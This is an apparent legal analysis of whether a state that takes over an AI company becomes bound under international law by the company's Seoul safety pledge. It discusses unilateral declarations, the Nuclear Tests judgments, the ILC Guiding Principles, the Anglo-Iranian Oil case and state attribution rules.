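# Unilateral declarations in international law and a state's adoption of a nationalized AI lab's safety pledge

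## The safety pledges, the takeover scenario and how states come to be bound

In international law, a unilateral declaration is a public statement by one state that creates a legal obligation if it shows the will to be bound. It needs no treaty, and no other state has to agree or reply. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states that have consented to its jurisdiction, applied this rule in 1974 when it held France to its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. In 2006 the International Law Commission (ILC), the United Nations body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law, adopted ten Guiding Principles on such declarations.

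Many of the largest AI companies have signed a common set of public safety commitments, and during 2026 American politicians began to talk openly about the government owning part or all of such companies. If a government took over an AI company and then praised the company's safety commitments, or published them as its own, other governments would want to know whether it had legally bound itself to keep them.

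### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the pledge). The summit was the second in a series of government meetings on AI that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the two governments had secured the commitments from the firms. Nine of the 16 are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, Zhipu.ai of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. More organizations joined later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an addition on 7 February 2025,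 just before the next summit, in Paris.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI policy documents, is a short text with eight numbered commitments under three "outcomes". Under commitments I to V, which concern risk, each company is to assess the dangers of its most capable models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how it will keep risks below them, decide in advance what it will do if a model reaches one, and keep improving at all of this. Commitment VI covers accountability inside the company, such as who is responsible and with what resources. Commitments VII and VIII cover openness to outsiders, including governments.

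Each signatory also undertook to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, setting out its own risk thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. Because the common text leaves the thresholds to the companies, a government that adopted "the pledge" after a takeover would have to make clear whether it meant only that text or also the framework of the company it now owned.

The signatories called their commitments voluntary and reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change in public. Under the text, companies take advice on thresholds, where appropriate, from their "home government", meaning that of the country where they have their headquarters, and share with it details too sensitive to publish. The signatories assumed that company and government are separate, but after a takeover the home government would be advising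 itself.

Governments did little at Seoul beyond announcing the companies' pledge and applauding it. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2024* (2024) quotes the South Korean minister, Lee, as saying "we warmly welcome" the commitments. That is an endorsement, which means praising or supporting a pledge without making the promise oneself. Neither host government went further and re-issued the pledge, which would have meant publishing its content as the government's own promise. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes a separate ministerial statement in which 27 nations agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, a different undertaking from the companies'.

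### Stakes, control and nationalization

Here, a takeover means that a government acquires ownership or control of a company. The American debate of 2026 has mostly been about measures short of that.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump told reporters aboard Air Force One that "pieces could be given to the American public", making the public a partner of the AI companies. Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, relayed reports of the plan behind the remark, under which OpenAI would donate shares to the government, a public fund would hold them, and American households would share in the profits. White House officials had reportedly been discussing the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for over a year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, named Anthropic and xAI as other candidates.

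Days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a much larger transfer, through a law that would make the top AI companies pay a one-time 50% tax in stock into a fund that distributes gains to the public. *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (Axios, 2026) contrasted this with Trump's idea, under which companies would hand over stakes voluntarily. Neither proposal had a ready legal route, and *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that no mechanism existed for the public stake Trump had in mind.

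In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company and had proposed that other American AI firms do the same. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026). The president's clearest statement came in an interview with TIME (2026), conducted at the White House on 28 September and published on 1 October. Asked whether he would nationalize the leading labs, Trump said no. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had in the chipmaker Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Stan (2026) reported in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* that Anthropic and the administration had both denied discussing a stake in that company. Trump's interview answers do not prevent him, let alone a successor, from changing course.

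Others want full nationalization. The journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for it at the end of October in a column for the news site Zeteo, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), and expanded on the argument three days later. Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few owners. Some of the industry's own researchers see a real chance that it will kill everyone, and the public, which cannot see inside the labs, cannot tell a sincere warning from a sales pitch. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman therefore treats ownership as a question of sovereignty and argues that the owners should get nothing. France, by contrast, paid heavily for the companies it nationalized in the 1980s. Ackerman proposes using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put government orders ahead of a firm's other business. The act is a doubtful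 basis for seizing a company. Congress let its original requisitioning powers lapse in 1953, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the steel mills without authority from Congress. Confiscation without payment would probably need a new statute, and it would face the constitutional rule that the government must pay for what it takes.

Some opponents of state ownership agree on little else. Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution sets off calls for central management or public ownership in the name of safety, security or jobs. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), attacks the hypocrisy of politicians who denounced their opponents as socialists and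 now collect shares in private firms. David Sacks, until recently the White House's lead adviser on AI, has also cautioned against government stakes, partly, Axios reported, because of what Democrats might do with them once in power.

A government that owns shares in AI companies gains when they grow, as Axios pointed out, and Trump told TIME that the Intel stake had already made the government about "$60 billion". A safety threshold that stops a model from being sold would cost the government revenue, so other states might reasonably ask for something firmer than its good intentions.

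The legal question depends a good deal on what the government would hold. A minority stake gives it a share of the profits and some votes. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, or 9.9% of the company, according to Quartz (2026). Intel described the holding as passive, with no seat on the board. A 5% stake in OpenAI on similar terms would leave the company's management and safety framework in place.

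Control is the power to decide what the company does, and it does not require many shares. When Nippon Steel of Japan bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government obtained a "golden share", a single share that carries a veto over certain decisions. A government can also direct a company without owning shares in it. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the wide release of its model GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, and Anthropic suspended access to its most advanced models because of a government order meant to keep them from foreign nationals. BNN Bloomberg reported that the government lifted its curbs on Anthropic's models on 30 June.

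In full nationalization, the strongest form of takeover, the state owns the company outright and is responsible for how it is run. No government has done this to any of the large American labs, although one signatory of the pledge, the Technology Innovation Institute, has belonged to the government of Abu Dhabi from the start. The following chapters mostly assume full nationalization because it gives the best case for holding the state to the company's pledge, and if the pledge does not pass to a state that owns the whole company, it will not pass to one that owns 5 percent.

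### Treaty, custom and unilateral declaration

States take on most of their international obligations by treaty, an agreement between them that they intend international law to govern. An agreement can be a treaty whatever the states call it. In 1994 the ICJ found that the minutes of a meeting, signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain, were a binding agreement. But a treaty needs at least two parties, and no treaty obliges a state to carry out the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

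The second way a state can become bound is through custom. A customary rule exists when states follow a practice widely and consistently because they believe the law requires it. Diplomatic immunity was custom for centuries before states wrote it into a convention in 1961. Public safety pledges by AI companies are only a few years old, and both companies and governments have called them voluntary, which is close to the opposite of states accepting them as law.

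The remaining route is a unilateral declaration. The ICJ's Statute lists treaties, custom and general principles of law as sources of law and omits unilateral declarations, but the Court accepts that they can create obligations. This is attractive in the takeover scenario because a government could incur a duty to every other state by what it announced on the day it took over a lab, without negotiating with anyone. That ease also makes lawyers careful with the rule, since governments make announcements all the time and few ministers would speak freely if each one risked creating a legal obligation.

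A private company such as OpenAI or Mistral AI cannot conclude a treaty or make a unilateral declaration in the sense of international law. It can sign contracts, and a domestic court may hold it to its advertising or to what it tells investors. But while a company is private, its signature on the pledge gives no foreign government a claim under international law against the company's home state. Any such claim would have to arise from something the state itself does or says.

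### Political commitments and why the difference matters

Governments often make political commitments, which are promises to one another that they mean to keep but do not mean to be law. The classic example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states of Europe and North America promised to respect one another's borders and their citizens' human rights. Its drafters signaled that it was not a treaty by stating that it was not eligible for registration under Article 102 of the United Nations Charter, the article under which states register their treaties. Governments like political commitments because they are quick to make, usually need no vote in parliament, and are easy to revise. Such commitments can be very influential. Dissidents in Eastern Europe used the Helsinki text against their own governments for years.

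The difference between a political commitment and a binding one matters when a government changes its mind. In 2015 the State Department told Congress that the nuclear deal with Iran was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, and rested on political commitments. In 2018 a new president withdrew from the deal and reimposed sanctions. Iran sued the United States at the ICJ, but it based its case on a 1955 treaty of friendship, which was binding and still in force.

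If the promise had been legally binding, it would have outlasted the change of president, because a legal obligation belongs to the state, not to the government of the day. A state that breaks a legal obligation must stop and repair the harm, and it cannot use its domestic law as an excuse. The injured state may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending a duty it owes to the offender. If the broken commitment was only political, the injured state is limited to steps that are lawful anyway, such as protesting or cutting off cooperation.

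Suppose a state has nationalized a lab and announced that it will not deploy any model whose risks it cannot keep below a set threshold. A rival state slows its own program in response. Two years later the first state deploys such a model. The rival can call the deployment illegal and demand that it stop if the announcement was a binding declaration, but if it was a political commitment, the rival has misjudged the first state and can speed up again. A cautious government would want to know which it was before slowing down.

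If a state takes over a company that has made a safety pledge, and then endorses or re-issues the pledge, does the state then owe other states a legal obligation to do what the pledge describes? The answer may well depend on whether the government keeps silent after the takeover, praises the pledge or publishes it under its own name. No court has decided the question for any of these cases.

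## The Nuclear Tests cases: how public statements became a legal obligation

The rule that a state can bind itself by a public statement rests largely on two judgments that the ICJ delivered on 20 December 1974, in cases that Australia and New Zealand had brought against France over nuclear tests in the Pacific. The two judgments use nearly the same words, and lawyers usually cite the Australian one. The Court found that France had taken on a legal obligation through a presidential press conference and a handful of other statements, even though no French official had said that France was accepting one. Any argument that a government is bound by what it announces about a nationalized lab has to start from that finding.

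### The lawsuits

France exploded nuclear devices in the atmosphere over French Polynesia every year from 1966 to 1972 except 1969, mainly at Mururoa atoll, about 6,000 kilometers east of the Australian mainland. Australia complained that fallout was landing on its territory, while France maintained that the amounts were negligible and did not endanger health. Australian governments had expressed regret and concern about French testing for ten years, but on 3 January 1973 a newly elected Labor government told France for the first time that the tests were unlawful and asked for a formal assurance that they would end. France gave none, and on 9 May Australia and New Zealand brought cases against France at the International Court of Justice.

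In the *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974), Australia asked the International Court of Justice to declare that further atmospheric tests were inconsistent with international law and to order France not to carry out any more. New Zealand later maintained that its own claim had been wider, covering radioactive contamination from nuclear tests of any kind.

France told the Court in a letter of 16 May 1973 that the Court manifestly had no jurisdiction, and it sent no lawyers and filed no pleadings. Australia relied on a 1928 treaty on the peaceful settlement of disputes, which France denounced in January 1974, and on a separate French declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction. In June 1973 the Court issued an interim order that France should avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia. France went ahead with two more series of tests, in mid-1973 and mid-1974. The hearings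 of July 1974 dealt only with whether the Court could take the case, and the Court never heard argument on whether the tests were lawful.

### What French officials said in 1974

France elected a new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, in May 1974. In the Australian case, the International Court of Justice took into account six statements the French authorities made between 8 June and 11 October about future tests.

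| Date | Speaker and occasion | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Office of the President, in a communiqué issued as a decree closed off the test zone for the summer | France "will be in a position to pass on to the stage of underground explosions" after the summer series |
| 10 June | French Embassy in Wellington, in a note to New Zealand's foreign ministry | The coming atmospheric tests "will, in the normal course of events, be the last of this type" |
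| 25 July | The president, at a press conference | He had made it clear "that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last" |
| 16 August | The defense minister, in a television interview | The government had done its best to ensure that the 1974 tests would be the last in the atmosphere |
| 25 September | The foreign minister, in the United Nations General Assembly | France could now continue its program underground and had "taken steps to do so as early as next year" |
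| 11 October | The defense minister, at a press conference | There would be no atmospheric tests in 1975, and France was ready to go underground |

The embassy's note had qualified France's promise with the words "in the normal course of events". The president did not use them on 25 July. When someone at the defense minister's press conference on 11 October remarked that the minister had not used them either, he agreed. The Court concluded from this that whatever proviso the phrase had implied no longer applied. The exchange is a weak basis for that conclusion, since the minister did not say that France had dropped the proviso, and he was speaking only of 1975. The promise's lack of a time limit comes from the president's words "the last".

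Australia did not think it had received a promise. Its attorney-general, Lionel Murphy, told the Court on 4 July that no one could read the communiqué as "a firm, explicit and binding undertaking". On 26 September he told the Australian Senate that the foreign minister's speech had not changed this. Murphy argued that a government that says it is preparing to test underground has not said it will never again test in the atmosphere. France had given Australia nothing that would legally protect it if France changed its mind.

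### From statements to an obligation

In paragraphs 43 to 46 of the Australian judgment, the Court held that a state's declaration about a legal or factual situation creates an obligation when the state intends to be bound by its terms. A public undertaking made with that intent is binding even outside negotiations. The Court did not require a concession in return, acceptance or even a reply, because such a requirement would contradict the unilateral nature of the act.

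The Court added that many unilateral acts create no obligation, and that a court must interpret the act to determine whether the state intended to be bound. It called for a restrictive interpretation of statements that would limit a state's freedom of action, which means reading a doubtful promise as limiting the state no more than its words require.

International law prescribes no particular form for such a promise, so a state can make one orally or in writing, provided its intention is clear. The Court took this point from its 1961 decision in a dispute between Cambodia and Thailand over the temple of Preah Vihear. The Court based the binding force of such promises on good faith. States must honor their treaties because international cooperation depends on trust, and the judges applied the same reasoning to unilateral declarations. Other states may place confidence in a declaration and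 are entitled to demand that its maker honor it.

The Court then applied these rules to France. It treated the president's public statements as acts of the French state and read them together with those of his ministers, so no single sentence had to be sufficient alone. It refused to be bound by Australia's reading, since Australia had not made the statements. France had addressed the whole world (*erga omnes*, a term for what is addressed or owed to all states) and had to assume that others might rely on what it said. Its officials were also talking about the tests over which Australia had sued. The Court concluded from the substance of the statements and these circumstances that France had undertaken to hold no more atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. It added that France had not reserved an arbitrary power to reconsider, although the obligation went no further than the words France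 had used in public.

This finding ended the case because, in the Court's view, Australia's real aim had been to stop the tests, and France was now obliged to stop them. The Court found by nine votes to six that the claim "no longer has any object" and that there was nothing left to decide. It did not rule on whether the tests had been lawful. In paragraph 60 the Court declined to assume that France would break its word, but it said Australia could ask it to examine the situation if "the basis of this Judgment" were affected. France's withdrawal from the 1928 treaty would not by itself prevent such a request.

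The difficult step in the Court's reasoning is inferring a promise from a plan. Every French statement showed that the government intended to stop testing in the atmosphere, but a government can intend to end a program without intending to owe other states a duty not to resume it. The Court inferred the intention to be bound from context. France's head of state had spoken publicly and repeatedly about conduct that Australia and New Zealand were asking the Court to forbid, and Australia had said that a binding assurance would satisfy it. If a government reissued an AI company's pledge on the day it took over the company, there would probably be no such lawsuit, and a court would have little evidence of intent beyond the words themselves.

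### Dissents and critics

In their *Joint Dissenting Opinion*, four of the six dissenting judges accused the majority of rewriting Australia's claim (Onyeama, Dillard and colleagues, 1974). Australia had described the declaration of illegality as its main request, and had said that it would not need an order if France agreed to respect such a declaration. The majority had treated the declaration only as a means of stopping the tests. The dissenters thought that it mattered in its own right, because France had carried out 12 tests in 1973 and 1974, after Australia filed its case, and Australia had left open the possibility of claiming damages for them. A promise about 1975 and later years could not settle whether those 12 tests were lawful.

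The dissenting judges also objected that the Court had decided what Australia really wanted without asking it. Australia could not bring a new case, since France had by then withdrawn from the instruments that gave the Court jurisdiction. The majority had considered reopening the hearings but saw no useful purpose in doing so, because Australia had itself brought the June communiqué before the Court and had commented publicly on a later statement. This reasoning is weakest for the press conference of 11 October, on which the Court relied heavily without quoting any Australian comment about it.

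This dispute was about how to read Australia's claim and has little effect on the rule on unilateral declarations. The four dissenters took no position on the rule because nobody had argued it before the Court. But in *The International Legal Effects of Unilateral Declarations*, Rubin (1977) counted only six of the 15 judges behind the key paragraphs, based on the separate opinions. Three members of the majority did not endorse the reasoning. One of them, Judge Forster, wrote that the claim had been pointless from the start and that he saw the move underground "simply as a technical step forward", not as any kind of concession by France.

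Judge de Castro did address the rule in a separate dissent. According to Rubin, he accepted it only for the sake of argument, then proposed a stricter version that required something like what English lawyers call consideration, meaning something given in exchange for the promise. De Castro also considered the French statements political statements about national defense, and saw no sign that France had wanted to create a duty toward the whole world.

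Even some judges who voted with the majority doubted that France had promised anything, which raises the suspicion that the Court found an intention because it needed one. It had reasons not to rule on the tests themselves. Franck (1975), in *Word Made Law*, saw the judgment as a way to avoid a confrontation with France and, indirectly, with China, which was also still testing in the atmosphere. Either might well have ignored an unfavorable ruling, and France had already disregarded the interim order of 1973.

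Franck nevertheless welcomed the rule. He compared the case to *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 decision in which the United States Supreme Court denied an office-seeker his commission but established its own power to strike down laws. He argued that states in a nuclear age need to be able to signal their plans credibly. He was less worried than other critics about France's private intentions. In his view, if an official with apparent authority makes an express commitment about the state's future conduct, a court should ask only whether other interested states could reasonably take it as a commitment.

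Asking what listeners could reasonably assume is more workable than searching for a government's state of mind, but the test does not fit the 1974 facts well. Australia, the state with the greatest interest in a French promise, had examined the statements and concluded that they did not amount to one. But Australia was a litigant, and it would have weakened its own case by agreeing that France had already given it what it wanted. A court applying this test would have to allow for that.

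The absence of reliance did trouble Franck. In American and English law, a promise given for nothing in return can become enforceable once the person who received it has acted on it. Australia and New Zealand had instead continued their lawsuits. Only the Court acted on the French statements, by dropping the case. Franck inferred that a unilateral promise may be binding from the moment a state makes it, even if no one ever relies on it. He admitted to "mild distress" that a state might then be unable to withdraw a promise on which nobody had yet acted. He also wondered whether requiring reliance still made sense when any specific promise by one state affects the planning of all the others. In the takeover scenario, a rival state would therefore not have to prove that it slowed its own AI program because of the first state's promise, although such proof would help if the first state later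 withdrew the promise.

Franck also applied the rule to President Nixon's assurance to President Thieu of South Vietnam that the United States would "react vigorously" to a new North Vietnamese offensive. The assurance helped win Thieu's consent to the Paris peace accords, and Franck concluded that it bound the United States in international law, whatever Congress later did to limit the president's power to carry it out. Many governments would be alarmed to learn that such a loose phrase could bind them. The example is also doubtful because the ILC later required clear and specific wording.

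Rubin was more hostile to the rule itself. He pointed out that the older precedents mostly concerned statements that governments had made while negotiating with each other or appearing before a court. In the best known, from 1933, the Norwegian foreign minister's oral assurance about Greenland was part of an exchange with Denmark. Rubin also recalled that in 1957, when Egypt made a unilateral declaration about the Suez Canal, France told the United Nations Security Council that a state could amend or annul such a declaration in the same way as it had issued it. A government that held this view seems unlikely to have believed in 1974 that a press conference would bind it.

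McWhinney replied to Rubin in the same journal with *Legal Effects of Unilateral Declarations* (1977). He did not deny that the Court had been pragmatic. The 1973 interim order had passed by only eight votes to six, with the president and another important judge absent through illness, and its political consequences had been unfortunate. One judge in the 1974 majority had feared that continuing the case would drive states away from the Court. McWhinney thought six votes was a respectable number for a novel proposition on such a divided bench, and added that the Court had returned to the principle in 1976 by twelve votes to one. Rubin had feared that courts would turn a state's own words against it, and McWhinney answered that the states concerned had welcomed the result. This has some support on the Australian side, since Franck cites a January 1975 report in *Le Monde* that the Australian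 prime minister accepted the French president's statement as binding.

These replies explain why the judgment worked, but they do not establish that France meant to bind itself. The unusual circumstances of 1974 also limit the judgment's value as a precedent for AI. Finding an obligation allowed the judges to close an awkward case while requiring little of France, which had already decided to test underground. A claim based on a safety pledge would probably reach a court only after the state had deployed a dangerous model, and finding an obligation would then be the first step toward holding the state responsible for a breach. Judges would therefore have more reason to examine closely whether the state had promised anything.

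### New Zealand's return in 1995

On 13 June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced a final series of eight underground nuclear tests in the South Pacific, to begin that September. New Zealand could not simply file a new case, because France no longer accepted the Court's general jurisdiction. On 21 August it instead asked the Court to resume the old proceedings, relying on the reopening clause in paragraph 63 of the 1974 judgment in its own case. Australia and four Pacific island states applied to join.

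The International Court of Justice's *Request for an Examination of the Situation in Accordance with Paragraph 63* (1995) gives both sides' arguments in detail. New Zealand contended that the 1974 judgment rested on both France's promise and the assumption, which everyone then shared, that moving the tests underground would end the contamination. Newer evidence suggested that underground explosions had already released some radioactive material into the sea, and that further explosions might split the atoll open. Environmental law had also developed since 1974, and New Zealand argued that France now had to assess the effects of the tests before carrying them out. France replied that its commitment had always had two inseparable parts, an end to atmospheric tests and a move underground, so by testing underground it was doing what it had announced.

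The Court held hearings on 11 and 12 September, a few days after the first explosion, and dismissed the request on 22 September by twelve votes to three. It accepted that paragraph 63 had created a special procedure for returning to the Court, separate from the ordinary procedures for interpreting or revising a judgment. But this procedure was available only if the basis of the 1974 judgment had been affected. The Court identified that basis as France's undertaking to conduct no more atmospheric tests, so only a return to atmospheric testing would have affected it. The Court therefore could not consider the new evidence about underground tests or the new environmental law, although it noted that its order did not release states from their duty to protect the environment.

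Judge Weeramantry disagreed, according to *Request for an Examination of the Situation in Accordance with Paragraph 63* (1995), the United Nations' summary of the order and its opinions. He wrote that New Zealand was complaining of the same damage from the same cause as in 1973, and that the Court would never have regarded the dispute as over if it had known in 1974 what scientists knew in 1995. Kelly reported for Reuters that New Zealand's prime minister, Jim Bolger, told reporters the decision rested on "purely technical grounds", while the French foreign minister called it a victory for good sense.

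Both men had a point. New Zealand lost because France had promised only to give up one method of testing, not to stop contaminating the ocean, which was what its neighbors feared. Similarly, if a state promised not to deploy a dangerous AI model, then trained one and used it only inside its intelligence agencies, other states might find that the promise did not cover the danger they feared.

The 1995 proceedings also bear on the old charge that the Court had invented the French promise. France, which had not appeared before the Court in 1973 or 1974, did so in 1995 and described its 1974 statements as a commitment that it had made and kept. This served its interests, because its best defense was that the commitment covered only atmospheric tests, but France did not dispute that it had made the promise. Twelve judges treated the undertaking as the basis of the 1974 judgment, twice as many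 as Rubin had counted in support of the rule, although in 1995 they only had to decide what the earlier judgment meant.

### How the ILC arrived at guiding principles

The ILC first listed unilateral acts of states as a possible topic in 1996, a year after New Zealand's defeat. It took the subject up in 1997, aiming to set out general rules, and appointed one of its members as special rapporteur to prepare the drafts. The ILC usually produces draft articles that governments can turn into a treaty, as they did with the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. By 1999 the special rapporteur had proposed seven articles on unilateral acts, covering matters such as who may speak for a state and what makes an act invalid.

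The project then slowed. The General Assembly had to ask governments year after year for information about their practice, according to the International Law Commission's history of the topic. From 2003 a working group under the French lawyer Alain Pellet, who had been one of France's advocates in the 1995 proceedings, tried to move the project forward. In 2005 the Commission studied 11 examples of unilateral acts, including promises, protests, waivers and territorial claims. The examples had little in common except that in each one a state had acted alone.

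Rodríguez Cedeño (2006) summarized the disagreement in *Ninth report on unilateral acts of States*, his last as special rapporteur. Two members, Ian Brownlie and Martti Koskenniemi, considered the acts too diverse and too dependent on context to be covered by draft articles. Others still believed that a general regime was possible. Pellet warned that states must remain free to make political statements without constantly worrying that they were taking on legal commitments. Governments were divided too. The United Kingdom wanted the ILC to set the topic aside, and the United States doubted that it was suitable for codification. Other governments asked for a short set of conclusions by 2006. The British and American positions are relevant when interpreting what these two governments say about AI.

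On 4 August 2006 the International Law Commission (ILC) adopted the Guiding Principles, with a commentary on each. The ILC (2006) explained that lawyers from different legal traditions defined a unilateral act differently. Some required an express statement of the will to be bound, while others included any conduct by one state that had legal effects. The ILC therefore confined the principles to formal declarations that a state makes with the intent to create obligations. It acknowledged that informal conduct, and in some situations even silence, can also bind a state, but it left those cases out. If a government takes over a lab and says nothing about the pledge, the Guiding Principles give other states no guidance on how to interpret its silence.

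On 4 December 2006 the General Assembly took note of the principles and commended their dissemination. The principles are not a treaty, and the ILC cannot make law, so their authority comes mainly from the court decisions they restate. The ICJ's judgments are formally binding only on the parties to each case. Judges and government lawyers would probably still start with the principles, because nothing else states the rules so compactly. The principles carry the most authority where they repeat what the Court had already held, and less where the ILC had to fill a gap, as with Principle 10's list of factors for deciding whether a state may withdraw its promise.

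### Principles 1, 3, 5 and 6

Under the basic rule in Principle 1, declarations that a state makes publicly and that show its will to be bound "may have the effect of creating legal obligations". When they do, their binding force rests on good faith, and the states concerned may rely on them and insist that the declaring state respect them. The ILC took this almost directly from the 1974 judgments. In its commentary, it treats publicity as an important indication that a state meant to commit itself, and cites Egypt's 1957 declaration on the Suez Canal and Jordan's 1988 renunciation of its claims to the West Bank as examples. But publicity is only evidence of that intention, since governments also publish strategies, press releases and summit communiqués, and the word "may" leaves room for public statements that bind no one.

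The ILC did not fully resolve the difficulty that critics of the 1974 judgments had raised. In the preamble to its principles, it conceded that it is often hard to tell whether a state's obligation comes from the intent it expressed or from the expectations it created in others. Principle 1 concerns the speaking state's will, but a court can usually judge that will only by asking how a reasonable listener would have understood the state's words.

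Under Principle 3, the legal effect of a declaration depends on its content, on all the factual circumstances in which the state made it, and on the reactions of others. This is compatible with the Nuclear Tests judgment, in which the Court found a binding promise although Australia had denied that there was one, if reactions are evidence of a binding promise and not a condition for it. In April 1995 the five permanent members of the Security Council, all nuclear powers, made statements on nuclear weapons to the Conference on Disarmament. States without nuclear weapons doubted that the statements were binding, and the International Law Commission thought the wording proved them right. If a government re-issued an AI pledge and other governments thanked it for a "voluntary" step, that word would be evidence against any later claim that it had bound itself.

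Under Principle 5, a state may make its declaration orally or in writing. The French statements of 1974 included a communiqué, a diplomatic note, a letter from the president, a speech to the General Assembly and remarks at press conferences. The ILC also concluded from them that a series of declarations with the same general thrust can create a commitment even if none of them would have bound the state alone. A government that owned an AI lab could therefore gradually become bound. A minister might praise the company's safety thresholds in a speech, an official might tell a foreign counterpart that they remained in force, and the head of government might later say that the state would never go beyond them. A court could read the three statements together, provided that the speakers had the authority to commit the state (Principle 4) and the resulting commitment was clear and specific enough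 (Principle 7).

Under Principle 6, a state may address its declaration to the whole international community, to one or several states, or to other entities. Jordan addressed its 1988 statement to the world at large and also to Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which was not a state. Switzerland made promises to the United Nations about tax exemptions and privileges. A government that published an AI pledge under its own name would not have to name the countries it had in mind or send them a copy. At his press conference in October 1974, the French defense minister said that other governments could learn of the decision from the press, whether or not they had been officially told of it.

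## Why taking over a company does not by itself take over its promises

The Guiding Principles deal with declarations by states, but the companies that signed the pledge at Seoul were not speaking for any state. Under one clause of the text AGORA reproduces, the companies should align their risk thresholds with international agreements their home governments have joined. The signatories apparently expected states' obligations to come from those agreements, not from the pledge.

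The most demanding promise in the pledge is that a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. If a lab breaks even this promise while it is private, other states have no claim against its home state.

When a government buys all of a company's shares, the company remains the same legal person, with the same contracts and debts, and the pledge is still the company's. If the government instead dissolves the company and moves its staff into a ministry, domestic law decides which of the company's contracts the state must honor. But under the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), a state's breach of a contract does not by itself break international law. There must be something more, such as the state's courts denying justice to the other party.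 A voluntary pledge to the public is even harder to enforce than a contract, because there is usually no other party who can sue on it.

### The Anglo-Iranian Oil case

Britain once tried to turn a company's contract into an obligation between states. In 1951 Iran nationalized its oil industry, which the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, the British firm that later became BP, had been running under a 1933 concession. Britain sued Iran at the International Court of Justice. In the *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case* (1952), the Court read Iran's acceptance of its jurisdiction as covering only disputes about treaties that Iran had accepted after September 1932, so Britain needed a treaty from after that date. Britain argued that the concession had a "double character" as both a contract between Iran and the company and a treaty between the two governments.

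The argument had some basis. Iran had canceled the company's earlier concession in November 1932. Britain protested and, in December, took the matter to the Council of the League of Nations. The Council appointed a rapporteur, the two governments agreed to suspend the proceedings, and the company negotiated new terms with Iran. In October 1933 the rapporteur gave the Council the text of the new concession and declared the dispute between the two governments "finally settled". Both governments' representatives said they were satisfied.

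The Court rejected the argument and found, by nine votes to five, that it had no jurisdiction. Britain was not a party to the concession, so neither government could demand from the other what Iran and the company owed each other under it. When Britain went to the League, it was only protecting one of its nationals. Iran's only commitment to Britain was to negotiate with the company, and it had done so. The Council's role in the settlement made no difference, and placing the contract in the Council's records did not turn its terms into a treaty.

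This reasoning fits the Seoul pledge well as it stood in May 2024. Two governments had obtained the companies' signatures, announced them at an intergovernmental summit and published the text, but that did not make the text an agreement between governments. The pledge is a weaker candidate for such an agreement than the concession was, because Iran had at least signed the concession.

The analogy is less useful after a takeover, because Britain wanted the benefit of a promise Iran had made to a company, whereas other states would want to hold a government to a promise a company made before the government owned it. The Court did not have to decide whether an owner inherits such a promise. It also considered only whether there was a treaty or convention, and Britain did not argue that Iran had bound itself by a unilateral declaration. That argument would probably have failed too, since the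 Court observed that Iran had not made Britain "any pledge of any kind" about the new concession.

One part of the judgment might even help other states. Britain had compared its case to a dispute between France and Switzerland over customs zones, in which the ICJ's predecessor had treated a settlement as law between the two countries. The Court answered that customs directly concerned both countries, while the oil dispute arose from a private concession. A state's conditions for deploying a dangerous AI model seem closer to customs policy than to an oil concession. Other governments could use this to argue that a state-owned lab's safety thresholds are a proper subject for an obligation between states, but they would still have to show that the state had accepted such an obligation.

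### When the lab's acts become the state's

Even if the state has not inherited the promise, it may be responsible for what the lab does. This depends on attribution, the rules for when an act of a person or company counts as the state's own. The ILC set out these rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but they draw on a long line of court decisions, and in 1999 the ICJ described the rule about state organs as customary law.

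As a rule, the International Law Commission does not attribute private conduct to a state, even if the person or company has its nationality. It lists exceptions to this rule, four of which matter for a lab.

Article 4 covers the state's organs, such as ministries, courts and police forces. A government that made the lab part of its defense ministry would be responsible for everything the staff did in their official capacity. This would include selling subscriptions, because Article 4 also covers an organ's commercial conduct. If the lab in fact worked as a state organ, the government could not avoid responsibility by describing it as independent in domestic law.

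Under Article 5, a body outside the government can still act for the state when it is using governmental authority that the law has given it. The size of the state's shareholding is not decisive. The ILC's example is a railway company with police powers. Its use of those powers counts as an act of the state, but its ticket sales do not. If a statute allowed a nationalized lab to inspect and license other companies' models, its refusal of a license would be an act of the state, while the release of its own chatbot probably would not.

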